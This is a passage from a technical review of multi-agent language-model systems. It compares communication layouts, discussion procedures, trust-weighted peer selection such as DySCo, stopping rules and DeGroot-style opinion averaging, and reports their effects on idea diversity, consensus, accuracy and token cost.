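The flat groups in this comparison had no leader, but they were also made up of juniors. To separate the effects of leadership and seniority, Chen and colleagues tested senior and junior agents in flat groups. The seniors' proposals were slightly more diverse, so seniority alone doesn't seem to narrow a group's ideas. The effect of a leader is less clear, because the scores for groups with no leader and no distinct roles conflict. These groups scored 3.09 in one comparison, well above leader-led groups, but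 another comparison implies a score of about 1.66, well below them.

The low diversity of the expert groups may also come from their instructions, which required every proposal to combine AI, biology and medicine. Consistent with this, many of their neuroscience titles combined computational models, synapses and clinical uses.

Using different models can also add variety. When DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 each played one of the students, the within-topic score for flat groups rose from 2.76 to 3.40.

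#### The cost in quality

DeepSeek-V3 also graded 60 proposals from each kind of group on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Group | Pooled diversity | Overall quality | Novelty | Workability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, juniors | 8.08 | 7.88 | 6.48 | 7.95 |
| Leader-led | 6.93 | 8.03 | 7.08 | 6.43 |
| Senior, mid-career and junior | 6.08 | 8.32 | 7.92 | 6.43 |
| No distinct roles | 5.57 | 7.95 | 6.75 | 7.03 |
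| Experts from three fields | 4.65 | 8.50 | 8.02 | 6.42 |

The most diverse groups scored 0.62 points below the least diverse in overall quality, and only 0.15 below the leader-led groups. Every kind of group scored between 7.88 and 8.50, so the 0.62-point gap is the whole range. Chen and colleagues call the loss of quality modest because diversity differed by 74%, but percentages on such different scales aren't comparable. The juniors' proposals were the most varied as a set and the easiest to carry out, but individually they scored lowest for novelty.

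The instructions probably also account for some of this, because they limited the junior who wrote the proposal to a beginner's level and called for the expert writer to propose a method nobody had suggested. The same model wrote and graded the proposals, and no human checked the quality scores. The experiment therefore gives only a rough idea of how much diversity lowers quality.

### Writing alone first and working in subgroups

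Chen and colleagues conclude that dense communication makes groups converge too soon, but they compared discussion procedures rather than graphs of different densities. In the standard procedure, agents speak in sequence. In the nominal group technique, which comes from human meetings, each agent writes without seeing the others' contributions before the discussion begins. A third procedure divides the agents into subgroups. In a fourth, called recursive, all the agents see the whole conversation from the start and speak in turn.

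Discussions started with more variety when agents first wrote alone than under the standard procedure. Subgroups became more varied midway and kept up more criticism in later turns, as rated by another language model. Both results suggest that a period of separation delays agreement within a discussion, much as breaks in contact helped human groups explore.

The results for the finished proposals are less encouraging, because the recursive procedure, which gives agents full visibility, produced at least as much variety as having them write alone first. With GPT-5.1, the average Vendi score within a topic was 1.66 for the standard procedure, 2.53 when agents wrote alone first, and 2.82 for the recursive procedure. With DeepSeek-V3 agents playing senior researchers, it was 2.67 when agents wrote alone first and 3.13 for the recursive procedure, which scored higher on all 20 topics. When the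 agents played students, the two procedures scored about the same.

One possible reason is that copies of one model tend to begin with the same ideas when they write alone, just as nearly all the grid-searching agents first chose the centre. In a shared conversation, agents who contribute later at least have something different to react to. The leader also took part in every round of the recursive discussions but missed two rounds in the procedure where agents wrote alone first, so the experiment can't show how much the solitary phase contributed.

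The subgroup procedure worked as follows:

1. The software divides the agents into subgroups at random.
2. Members of a subgroup speak in turn and see only their own subgroup's messages from that round.
3. The software forms new random subgroups for the next round, and each agent keeps a record of everything it has seen so far.
4. At the end, a leader reads the transcript of the last few rounds and writes the result.

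A mistake can't spread beyond its subgroup during a round, but when the subgroups change, agents carry both mistakes and good ideas with them. In step 4, a good idea from the first round never reaches the leader if nobody repeats it. Giving the leader every agent's first contribution would fix this with little overhead. Subgroups didn't help every model. With o1-mini, an early reasoning model, they were less diverse than the alternative, although the agents' roles weren't the same in all the groups compared.

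### Clusters that never merge

Subgroups that stay connected by a few links may never reach a common answer. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, tested this on the eight 16-agent graphs from the Mason–Watts experiment. The agents, which ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, played a naming game:

1. In each round, the software picks one connection at random.
2. The two agents it joins each choose one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice.
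3. Both gain 100 points if the letters match, and lose 50 if they don't.
4. Each agent remembers the choices from its last two, five or ten games.

No letter is better than another, so the game tests agreement rather than accuracy. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert ran it 18 times for each combination of graph and memory, for 432 runs of 1,600 rounds each.

Four of the graphs are labeled "decentralized" and four "centralized". The "centralized" graphs consist mainly of tight clusters with few links between them, and have long paths. None of them has a hub or coordinator. The "decentralized" graphs have shorter paths and less clustering.

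A run had settled once its number of surviving letters stayed close to its final level. The effect of memory on how long this took was opposite in the two kinds of graph:

| Games remembered | Rounds to settle, decentralized | Rounds to settle, centralized | Final matches, decentralized | Final matches, centralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 419 | 926 | 99.6% | 94.2% |
| 5 | 482 | 284 | 91.5% | 90.6% |
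| 10 | 615 | 190 | 85.2% | 89.1% |

The agents mostly chose the letter that their recent partners had used most, so an agent that remembers ten games takes longer to abandon an old letter than one that remembers two. Longer memory slows agreement on the decentralized graphs, where agents encounter letters from all over the group. In a tight cluster, an agent keeps meeting partners who also play with one another, so a long memory soon fills with the local letter. With short memories, one or two games with a partner from another cluster may be enough to unsettle an agent's choice.

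When agents settled quickly, they often agreed only within their clusters. More letters remained on centralized graphs than on decentralized ones at every memory length, and longer memory increased the number on both. On all eight graphs, agents that linked different parts of the graph matched their partners less often than other agents did.

Most connected pairs can match even when the group is divided. With three neighbours per agent, each of these graphs has 24 connections. If two camps use different letters and only two connections run between them, 22 of the 24 pairs match, or 92%, which is about the rate on the centralized graphs. Software that checks only whether neighbours agree could stop such a group and treat its work as finished, even though the group has two incompatible conventions.

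Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini made the same choice as Gemini in about 95% of 240 sampled situations, so the agents' way of choosing is probably not specific to one model. But Mehdizadeh and Hilbert didn't rerun whole games with the other models, and small differences could add up over 1,600 rounds.

Lasting clusters are useful when a group should keep several designs under consideration, but harmful when its members must share a file format or a definition. Waiting longer may not bring the clusters into agreement, because each has already settled on its own answer. The agents need either shorter memories and more links between clusters, or a final step in which one agent reads every cluster's answer and chooses a common one.

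## Changing the connections during the work and choosing when to stop

Most of the layouts so far keep the same connections throughout a discussion. If both of an agent's peers share its mistake, it may then wait many rounds for a correct answer to reach it, or never receive one. Software can change the connections between rounds without adding any messages, and there are three main ways to do it:

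- Random peer rotation draws new peers for each agent in every round.
- A small-world layout keeps an agent's nearby peers and adds a connection to a distant one, which can stay fixed or change from round to round.
- Selection scores every possible connection, using training, trust or disagreement, and keeps the connections with the highest scores.

The software also has to end the discussion at some point, and this choice affects cost much more than the choice of peers.

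### Random peers and distant shortcuts

Suppose eight agents each read two peers before each revision. In a ring, an agent's answer after two revisions can reflect its own first answer and those of the two nearest agents on each side, five of the eight in total. With random rotation, the chance that another agent's first answer hasn't reached the agent by then, directly or through a peer, is (5/7)⁴, or 26%. The agent's answer can therefore reflect about 6.2 first answers on average, including its own.

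The difference is much larger in big groups. In a ring of 100 agents, an answer takes 50 rounds to reach the far side. If each agent instead has two random peers, a typical agent's answer can reflect most of the 100 first answers after about five revisions. Reshuffling neighbours also speeds agreement on conventions, so faster mixing isn't always an advantage.

Under random rotation, each agent reads a fixed number of peers, but the number of agents that read it varies. In the group of eight, there is about a 9% chance that nobody reads a particular agent in a given round, so a good answer can go unread. *PEAR* (2026) describes a way to avoid this, which is to keep one sparse graph and move the agents between positions in it based on their current answers and stated confidence. If the graph is a ring, every agent always has exactly two readers.

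Small-world layouts come from Watts and Strogatz, who studied graphs with tight local clusters and a few long-range connections. One way to make such a graph is to start with a regular one and redirect a small share of its connections at random. In a ring of eight agents, adding a single connection between two opposite agents lowers the average path length from 2.29 steps to 1.96.

*Rethinking Multi-Agent Intelligence Through the Lens of Small-World Networks* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared a complete graph, a ring, random rotation and a fixed small-world graph. Eight GPT-4o-mini agents answered questions in science and mathematics. The small-world graph was nearly as accurate as the best layouts and used nearly as few tokens, while random rotation was the most accurate and used the fewest tokens on several tasks.

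The groups differed more in how they moved toward consensus. On school mathematics, agreement under random rotation fluctuated from round to round and sometimes declined. Agreement rose more smoothly and varied less between runs with the small-world graph than with the ring or random rotation.

Smooth progress makes it easier to predict when a debate will end, but it is weak evidence that the answer is right. A group can also move steadily towards a wrong answer, and in this experiment the less steady layout was at least as accurate. The experiment was small and preliminary.

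The same paper proposes adding shortcuts where they are most needed, by connecting the least certain agent to the most confident one. Software could estimate certainty from semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly. The proposal is untested, and if the confident agent is wrong, the shortcut would pass its mistake to the agent most likely to accept it.

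### Choosing peers by trust and disagreement

A method called DySCo, short for dynamic sparse consensus, chooses the connections again in every round. Gou and Liu (2026), in *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus*, describe it as follows:

1. Each of n agents answers alone and states its confidence from 0 to 1. All agents start with the same trust weight, 1/n.
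2. The software scores each possible connection from a sender j to a reader i as
 s = αTⱼ + βcⱼ + γDᵢⱼ + δHᵢⱼ − ηLⱼ.
 Here T is the sender's trust weight, c its confidence, D how far the two agents disagree, H how relevant the sender's role is to the reader's task, and L the cost of reading the message.
3. Each agent reads the k senders with the highest scores.
4. Each chosen sender writes the reader a critique of at most 120 words, with its own answer, its main reason and a possible mistake in the reader's reasoning.
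5. The reader keeps or revises its answer. Its instructions tell it to give more consideration to trusted peers.
6. The software updates each agent's trust weight to λT + (1 − λ)[ρV + (1 − ρ)A], where V is a verifier's score for the agent's reasoning and A is its agreement with the majority.
7. The process repeats for up to R rounds, or ends early once the answers are concentrated enough. In the final vote, each agent counts in proportion to its trust weight times its confidence.

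The default values of α, β, γ, δ and η are 0.30, 0.20, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. In the first exchange all trust weights are equal, so if relevance and cost are also equal, only confidence and disagreement affect the ranking of senders. On a question with a definite answer, disagreeing adds 0.25 to a sender's score, while a difference in confidence can add at most 0.20. Each agent therefore reads the most confident peers who disagree with it. In the treasure chest run, the three agents that answered 665 would each read two of the other three agents and would not see one another's support for 665.

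The trust update favors the majority instead. Suppose λ and ρ are both 0.5 and the verifier scores all six agents 0.8. After one round, an agent in the majority has a trust weight of 0.53 and an agent outside it has 0.28, so at equal confidence the majority agent would count almost twice as much in a vote. Agents consider a minority answer at first, but if the verifier can't recognize good reasoning, the answer then loses weight just because it is in the minority.

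#### What DySCo saves and gains

With n agents and k peers per agent, DySCo requires at most Rnk messages over R rounds, compared with Rn(n − 1) in a complete graph. For six agents, three rounds and two peers each, the count falls from 90 to 36. A ring or random rotation with two peers per agent gives the same reduction, because the reduction comes from limiting the number of peers, not from the scoring.

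Gou and Liu tested six GPT-3.5 agents on 300 questions from each of three datasets, covering mathematics, logic and common sense. These are the averages:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 80.8% | 14,500 |
| Ring | 78.8% | 4,200 |
| Two random peers | 78.9% | 4,200 |
| Two peers chosen by trust alone | 80.2% | 4,200 |
| DySCo | 82.7% | 4,400 |

DySCo beat randomly chosen peers by almost four points, but it also adds tailored critiques, a verifier and a weighted vote. On the mathematics questions, removing the trust weights lowered accuracy from 84.3% to 81.5%, and removing the disagreement score lowered it to 82.1%. Since trust affects the vote and the revision instructions as well as the connections, these results don't show how much choosing better connections would help by itself.

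DySCo's groups also agreed sooner than fully connected ones. Gou and Liu measured disagreement on the logic questions by entropy, which is zero when all answers match and rises as they spread out. After one exchange, entropy had fallen from 1.54 to 0.62 with DySCo and to 0.88 in the fully connected groups, and DySCo was more accurate (76.8% compared with 74.5%). A sparse layout can therefore speed up consensus if the software picks influential connections.

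Gou and Liu warn that agents can come to trust those that were lucky or confident in the early rounds and gradually stop seeing the minority's reasoning. Very sparse selection can also split a group into separate clusters, they warn, and to counter this they suggest adding some connections at random. They also note that on questions of value, confidence and disagreement may not reflect quality at all. An agent with deviant values could score well on both and so be read by more agents than it would be in a ring.

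#### Reading one representative of each answer

*CONCAT* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses confidence and disagreement, but first groups the agents by answer. The most confident agent in each group becomes its leader. Only leaders read one another's responses, and the software drops the exchanges that a formula predicts will help least. In the treasure chest run, 595, 665 and 560 would have one leader each, so no leader would see that 665 had the most support. Hiding how many agents support each answer should weaken the majority's influence, although a final agent still reads everyone's answer.

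The method follows from a study of ordinary debates among two to five agents. On school mathematics, the share of agent pairs in which the agent reading the other's message went from wrong to right never exceeded 17%. A score equal to the sender's average confidence if the two agents disagreed, and zero if they agreed, predicted these corrections fairly well. If one pair led to a correction and another didn't, the score ranked the first higher 74% to 86% of the time, counting ties as half. But much of this accuracy may come from giving zero to pairs that already agree, where the sender has no correction to offer. When the agents disagree, a confident sender gets a high score whether it is right or wrong.

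### Learning a graph before the agents start

Other methods learn which connections to use and then keep them fixed. *Cut the Crap* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) presents AgentPrune, which learns a score for each possible connection from trial runs, much as EIB-Learner does. AgentPrune then removes the low-scoring connections once and uses the remaining graph for all later questions. Adding it to existing systems reduced their token use by 28.1% to 72.8%.

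Some of those connections may have been unnecessary. In groups of four GPT-3.5 agents, removing 10% to 30% of connections at random sometimes raised accuracy, by up to 2.83%. Later tests found little difference between learned and random removal.

*Dynamic Generation of Multi LLM Agents Communication Topologies with Graph Diffusion Models* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes software that designs a new graph for each task. It starts with a table of random numbers, one for each possible connection. A neural network removes the noise in small steps until each entry indicates either a connection or none. Running the agents on every candidate graph would take too long, so a smaller network predicts each candidate's accuracy and token use, and these predictions guide every step. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier method and 82.8% for ordinary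 debate.

*TopoDIM* (Sun, Ding and colleagues, 2026) also assigns a purpose to each connection. One agent may read another's answer, criticize it, or debate it for two turns. The group then works through the graph once, without repeated rounds. This used 46.41% fewer tokens than earlier methods.

### Two peers for up to 14 rounds

Learned and score-based methods need training, verifiers or extra rules, so they should at least beat random choice. In *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, Wang and colleagues tested whether they do, using eight copies of GPT-4o-mini. Each agent answered alone in round 1, then read two peers' responses in each later round, up to round 14. A majority vote decided the final answer. The questions came from five benchmarks, two on school science and one each on school mathematics, ten-option professional questions and graduate-level science.

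Three of the layouts were a ring, random rotation, and a small-world layout in which each agent kept one neighbour and drew one distant peer at random each round. Other groups switched between these layouts during the debate at a set round, at random, or according to how unsettled the answers were. Another group used connections learned with an adapted version of AgentPrune. The table gives averages over the five benchmarks.

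| How the agents' peers change | When the debate ends | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, no change | Round 14 | 76.27% | 57,250 |
| Small-world | Round 14 | 77.07% | 57,520 |
| Random rotation | Round 14 | 76.87% | 57,380 |
| Layout switches after round 5 | Round 14 | 75.73% | 57,390 |
| Layout switches at random | Round 14 | 75.86% | 57,500 |
| Layout depends on uncertainty | Round 14 | 76.53% | 57,320 |
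| Learned connections | Round 14 | 76.27% | 57,590 |
| Random rotation | Round 3 | 77.33% | 12,360 |
| Random rotation | Majority is stable | 76.13% | 13,820 |
| Random rotation | Majority is stable and uncertainty is low | 77.20% | 18,600 |
| Layout depends on uncertainty | Majority is stable and uncertainty is low | 76.80% | 18,840 |

Changing the layout made little difference. All seven groups that debated for 14 rounds scored within 1.4 points of one another and used almost the same number of tokens. Stopping the debate at round 3 with random rotation cut token use by 78% and gave the highest average accuracy in the table.

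#### How much of the difference is noise

Wang and colleagues repeated each test with five random seeds, which are starting values that make the agents sample different answers. Accuracy on individual benchmarks often varied by two to five points between seeds. On graduate-level science, random rotation scored 42.00%, with a standard deviation of 3.46 points, while the ring scored 40.67%.

The 0.6-point difference between the ring and random rotation could easily be chance, since its standard error is about 0.7 points if the five benchmarks vary independently. Nearly every benchmark score is a multiple of two-thirds of a point, which suggests that each score is based on about 150 answers. If so, the difference would be four or five answers out of 750.

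The three-round results also vary. Random rotation scored 43.33% on graduate-level science in separate three-round debates, but 48.67% when Wang and colleagues took the round-3 answers from a set of 14-round debates. Both tests used the same model and procedure, yet the gap of more than five points is larger than any difference between layouts on that benchmark. The saving in tokens is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

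#### Newer models

The researchers repeated part of the study with three newer models. These are average accuracies over three of the benchmarks:

| Model | Ring, round 14 | Random rotation, round 14 | Random rotation, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 74.0% | 74.4% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 83.8% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.0% | 84.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.9% | 79.3% | 82.0% |

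At round 14, neither the ring nor uncertainty-based switching had a clear advantage over random rotation in any of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and random rotation had no consistent advantage over them. Stopping at round 3 always saved tokens and gave the best average for every model except GPT-4.1, one of the four tested, mainly because longer debates helped it on school mathematics. A designer should therefore check a few longer debates before adopting a short limit.

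#### What equal degree leaves out

Every agent in the study read exactly two peers per round. This makes the comparison between layouts fair, but it means the study doesn't test density, so it can't show whether reading two peers is better than reading one or seven.

The small number of agents also limits what the study shows about rotation. In a group of eight, an answer can reach everyone within four exchanges even on a ring, and the full debates had 13 exchanges. Any large advantage of rotation is more likely to appear in big groups with short deadlines. The small-world layout was also only partly small-world, because agents that keep a single neighbour on a ring don't form tight clusters.

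### Measuring whether a debate has settled

A fixed limit wastes rounds on easy questions and may cut off useful discussion on hard ones. An adaptive rule tries to detect when the agents have finished. Wang and colleagues measure how unsettled a group is with

U = H/(2 ln n) + c/(2n),

where n is the number of agents and c is how many have changed their answer since the last round. H is the entropy of the answers, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of agents giving each answer. U is 0 when everyone agrees and nobody has changed, and 1 when all the answers differ and everyone has just changed.

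Suppose five of eight agents answer 665, three answer 595, and two of the eight have just switched. The entropy is

H = −(0.625 ln 0.625 + 0.375 ln 0.375) = 0.66,

so U = 0.66/(2 × 2.08) + 2/16 = 0.159 + 0.125 = 0.284.

The rule ends the debate when, for two rounds in a row, the most common answer is the same as in the round before and U is below 1/3. The five-to-three split therefore counts as settled, even though a quarter of the agents have just changed their answer. The simpler rule in the table ignores U and requires only the same majority answer in three consecutive rounds. Neither rule can stop before round 3, so neither can use less computation than a fixed limit of three rounds.

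U also determined the layout in the groups that switched according to uncertainty. These groups used a ring when U was below 1/3, the small-world layout up to 2/3, and random rotation above that. On a four-option question, U can exceed 2/3 only if at least six of the eight agents have just changed their answer. The groups would therefore have used random rotation very rarely, which may be why this method performed so much like the fixed layouts.

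Debates can also stall without reaching agreement. *HCP-MAD* (2026) uses pairs of agents and checks for two patterns: either each agent keeps switching to the other's previous answer, or each keeps repeating its own. In both cases, the software ends the exchange and passes the question to a further stage. This uses less computation than continuing to a fixed limit and avoids treating a deadlock as a decision.

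Any stopping rule has to count answers from the whole group, because neighbours can agree while the group is still divided, as in the experiment by Hirota and colleagues.

### Why a stable majority may still be wrong

U does not measure correctness, so it is 0 whether eight agents all give the right answer or all repeat the same mistake. Agents may keep an answer because they checked it, copied one another, or all made the same mistake at the start. In the debates that Wang and colleagues analysed in *From Debate to Decision*, a rule that stopped at the first unanimous answer never passed a question to a person, so every unanimous mistake became the system's decision.

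*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* offers a way to test whether agreement is a useful signal for a particular kind of question. After each round, a language model scores the agents' agreement from 0 to 1. The software divides the likelihood of that score if the debate has usefully converged by its likelihood if it hasn't. It adds up the logarithms of these ratios across rounds and stops the debate when the total rises above 2.94 or falls below −2.94, limits that correspond to a 5% error rate in each direction. In one example, an agreement score of 0.85 adds 4.71, which ends the debate after one round.

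The likelihoods came from 40 questions per benchmark, all with known answers. In debates among GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the method worked well on school mathematics. It stopped after 1.01 rounds on average and used 4.06 model calls per question, compared with 15 for a five-round debate. Its accuracy was 97.0%, compared with 99.0% for the five-round debate.

On general-knowledge questions, agreement scores were about the same whether the answer was right or wrong. The total rarely reached either limit, so 99.5% of debates ran to the maximum of eight rounds. Cost rose to 2.1 times that of the five-round debate, with no clear change in accuracy. The 40 test questions are enough to reveal this problem in advance. If agreement doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones on those questions, a designer should use a small fixed number of rounds.

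When to stop and which answer to return also affect each other. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) trains a separate model to make both decisions for debates among Llama-3.1-8B agents. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 57.3% when the model made both decisions, 52.3% when it chose only when to stop and a majority vote chose the answer, and 51.9% when it chose only the answer after three rounds of debate. Much of the benefit of stopping at the right time may be lost if a majority vote then picks the wrong answer.

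### Waiting until agreement lasts

In classical methods for getting unreliable machines to agree on a value, a value that a majority has accepted never changes. Language-model agents can change their answers after any round, so a majority in one round may be gone in the next. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, therefore designed a system, Aegean, that can commit to an answer only after at least α agents have supported it for β consecutive rounds.

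In their example, three agents work on a problem whose correct answer is 13, and α is 2:

| Round | Answers | Majority | Consecutive rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17, 17, 13 | 17 | 1 |
| 2 | 13, 17, 13 | 13 | 1 |
| 3 | 13 keeps its majority | 13 | 2 |

With β set to 1, the software returns 17 after the first round. With β set to 2, the change of majority restarts the count, and the software returns 13 after the third round. On school mathematics with three models, accuracy was 85% when β was 1 and about 98% when β was 2, 3 or 4, so two rounds of agreement gave most of the benefit. Time per problem roughly doubled between β = 1 and β = 4.

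Requiring more than a majority of models to agree did not improve accuracy. With five models on olympiad problems, accuracy was about 43% whether three, four or all five had to agree, but average time rose from 1,346 to 1,695 seconds as the requirement increased.

#### What the guarantee assumes

Ruan and colleagues prove that each answer Aegean returns is at least as good as those before it. The proof assumes that an agent that reads a set of solutions always produces one at least as good as the best of them. To support this assumption, they had DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, exchange solutions with the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's accuracy rose from 43% to 79% on general knowledge and from 3% to 54.4% on competition mathematics, while DeepSeek-R1's hardly changed.

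These gains are large, but the competition result doesn't satisfy the assumption. DeepSeek-R1 was right on 70% of those problems before the exchange, so an agent that always matched the best solution it read would have reached at least 70%. Earlier experiments also found that debaters often abandon right answers when their peers are wrong. Aegean's safe point therefore protects against a majority that is about to change, but not against a mistake that every agent keeps repeating.

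Aegean also stops waiting for slow agents once enough of the others agree. Together with its early stopping, this cut average response time by a factor of 1.2 to 20 across the tests, while accuracy stayed within 2.5 points of debates that waited for everyone. On competition mathematics, the slowest model took 371 seconds per round and the fastest took 6, so not waiting can save considerable time. However, a slow agent may have found a difficulty the others missed. When a mistake would be serious, it makes sense to wait for every agent at least in the last round.

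### Ending the debate without acting on the answer

Software can stop a debate because more rounds aren't worth running and still decline to act on the result. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang and colleagues ask each agent to give a probability for every possible answer, then average these across agents. They set a threshold using questions with known answers, and the software keeps every answer whose average probability reaches it. The system acts on the answer if only one remains, and a person chooses if several do.

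They set the threshold so that the correct answer should remain at least 95% of the time when the debate has a fixed number of rounds. The guarantee doesn't cover a debate that stops as soon as one answer is left. After four rounds, the method left more than one answer in 81.9% of the cases where the agents unanimously chose a wrong answer and 31.9% of the cases where they unanimously chose the right one, so people would have had to review many correct answers. Requiring an average probability of 0.95 for the top answer did about as well, flagging 79.4% of the wrong cases and 26.8% of the right ones.

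The amount of review depends on the subject. The method left a single answer at some point in the debate on 98.2% of mathematics questions but only 6.2% of law questions. The law figure was low because the final-round threshold let any answer with an average probability of about 0.3% stay in. Of the law questions the method settled before the last round, it answered 90.0% correctly, compared with 67.9% when the system acted on the first unanimous answer.

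## When the model matters more than the connections

In the last experiments, every agent ran on the same model, and groups with very different layouts ended up almost equally accurate. A theory of opinion averaging from the 1970s helps to explain this. It predicts that connections determine how fast a group agrees, and language-model agents often behave that way. Its prediction about which opinion the group settles on is much less accurate for these agents.

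### Agents that average

In DeGroot averaging, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, each agent holds a number, such as the probability it gives to a claim. In every round, it replaces that number with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' numbers. For the whole group,

x(t + 1) = Wx(t),

where x(t) lists the agents' numbers in round t and W is a table of weights. Each row of W shows how much weight one agent puts on every agent, itself included, and adds up to 1.

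Suppose A, B and C form a chain with B in the middle. A and C each put weight 2/3 on their own number and 1/3 on B's. B puts 1/3 on each of the three numbers.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

From round 1 on, the gap between A and C shrinks by a third each round, and the group approaches its starting average of 0.50. If A and C were also connected and everyone used weights of 1/3, all three would reach 0.50 after one round, so the extra connection would speed up agreement without changing the final value.

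The final consensus stays the same because the weights each agent receives also add up to 1. If A and C instead put half their weight on B, B's starting number counts for 3/7 of the final consensus and the others' for 2/7 each, so the group ends at 0.47. Jackson and Golub (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, study groups whose members start with independent, unbiased guesses. As such a group grows, its consensus approaches the truth only if even the most influential member's share of the consensus shrinks towards zero. They also show that how fast a group agrees need not be related to how accurate its consensus is.

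Algebraic connectivity measures how hard a graph is to split, and is zero if the graph is already in separate pieces. For six agents it is 6 in a complete graph, 1 in a ring or a star, and 0.27 in a chain. Formally, it is the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix with each agent's number of connections on the diagonal, −1 for every connection, and 0 elsewhere. The chain of three has a value of 1. Its agents each close a third of the gap to each neighbour per round, so the slowest-shrinking part of their disagreement is multiplied by 1 − 1/3 × 1, or 2/3, each round, as in the table.

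### Early agents behaved this way

Language-model agents seemed at first to fit the theory. In *Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking via Large Language Models*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 agents random positions between 0 and 100 and asked them to gather in one place, without suggesting a method. Most agents moved to the average of the positions they could see. Across 2,400 runs with two to eight agents, groups usually finished near their starting average, and the results varied less in larger groups. In groups of three, removing a connection slowed agreement but did not prevent it.

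There were exceptions. Two agents sometimes swapped positions indefinitely. In one run, an agent wrongly took 81 to be everyone's next position and moved there, and the others gradually followed.

The task made averaging attractive, because the agents had to meet and no position was better than another. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that averaging described some models well when five agents discussed a fictional person called Noah. Averaging fitted DeepSeek V3 almost perfectly and Mistral Large worst. However, the researchers estimated the averaging weights from the same 20-round conversations they were explaining, which makes a good fit easier to get. The models also had no existing opinion about Noah to return to.

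Later agents don't always agree even when nothing is at stake. In Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer's *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), groups of agents that only had to agree on a number often stalled or ran out of time.

### Measuring how a model changes its mind

In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Sahil Dhayalkar measured how agents revise a probability instead of assuming that they average. The study covered eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters and 45 claims. Fifteen claims were true, fifteen were popular myths and fifteen had no settled answer. Each exchange went as follows:

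1. The prompt gives a claim, such as that goldfish remember things for only three seconds, and asks for the probability that it is true.
2. The software inserts an answer as if the model had already given it, for example 20%.
3. A message reports another participant's estimate, for example 80%, without any reasons.
4. The model gives an updated probability. The software calculates the average of all possible two-digit answers, weighted by how likely the model is to produce each, so random sampling adds no noise.

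Each model went through 8,820 exchanges, one for every combination of seven inserted answers, seven peer estimates, four wordings and 45 claims. In another 315, the model was asked to reconsider without any mention of a peer. The total across eight models was 73,080 exchanges.

The measurements test three assumptions of balanced averaging: an agent's new number lies between the numbers it has seen, two agents' average stays the same when they read each other, and the wording of a message does not affect the weight it gets.

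| Model | New answer outside the range | Moved away from the peer | Drift, true claims | Drift, false claims | Effect of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 68.3% | 21.9% | +0.229 | +0.248 | 0.181 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.9% | 18.6% | +0.100 | +0.096 | 0.116 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.3% | 8.1% | +0.003 | −0.070 | 0.431 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.1% | 21.5% | +0.069 | −0.025 | 0.358 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34.0% | 13.2% | +0.102 | −0.015 | 0.346 |
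| Gemma-2-9B | 38.0% | 24.2% | +0.107 | −0.040 | 0.278 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.4% | 14.3% | +0.187 | −0.088 | 0.196 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.2% | 4.7% | +0.050 | −0.084 | 0.308 |

Drift is the change in a pair's average belief after one exchange. The effect of wording is the average gap between the highest and lowest final beliefs in simulations of large groups when only the wording changes. Balanced averaging would give zero in every column.

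#### Leaving the range

If an agent at 20% reads a peer's answer of 80%, a new answer of either 90% or 10% falls outside the range between the two numbers. The 10% answer also moves away from the peer. Dhayalkar proves that no set of non-negative weights on the visible numbers can produce such a move, and treats it as active repulsion.

A milder explanation is that the model's answer also depends on its own estimate of the claim's probability. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 0.5 to its previous answer of 0.60, 0.1 to a peer's answer of 0.40, and 0.4 to its own estimate of 1.00, meaning the claim is certainly true. Its new answer is 0.30 + 0.04 + 0.40, or 0.74. The agent has moved away from the peer despite giving the peer's answer a positive weight. This could happen often in the experiment, because the inserted answers did not depend on what the models would have answered.

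The exchanges without a peer support this reading. In seven of the eight models, only 3.7% to 12.7% of answers left the range in the direction opposite to the one the model took when simply asked to reconsider. The smallest model was the exception, at 38.0%.

#### Changing the average

The two smallest Qwen models drift upwards about equally on true and false claims, so they seem to be agreeing with whatever the prompt mentions. Llama drifts up on true claims and down on false ones. This also breaks the rule that the average stays fixed, but a designer would want it, because a group that always preserved its starting average could never correct a mistake that most of its members shared.

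#### Changing the wording

The peer stated its estimate plainly, confidently, hesitantly or in a long neutral message. In simulated groups of Qwen2.5-7B, final belief averaged 0.76 with plain messages and 0.73 with long ones, but 0.48 with confident ones and 0.49 with hesitant ones. Length therefore mattered much less than expressed confidence, although greater confidence didn't simply make messages more effective. Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* that an agent's influence changes with the input and with how confident the agent appears.

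### Twelve agents and ten thousand

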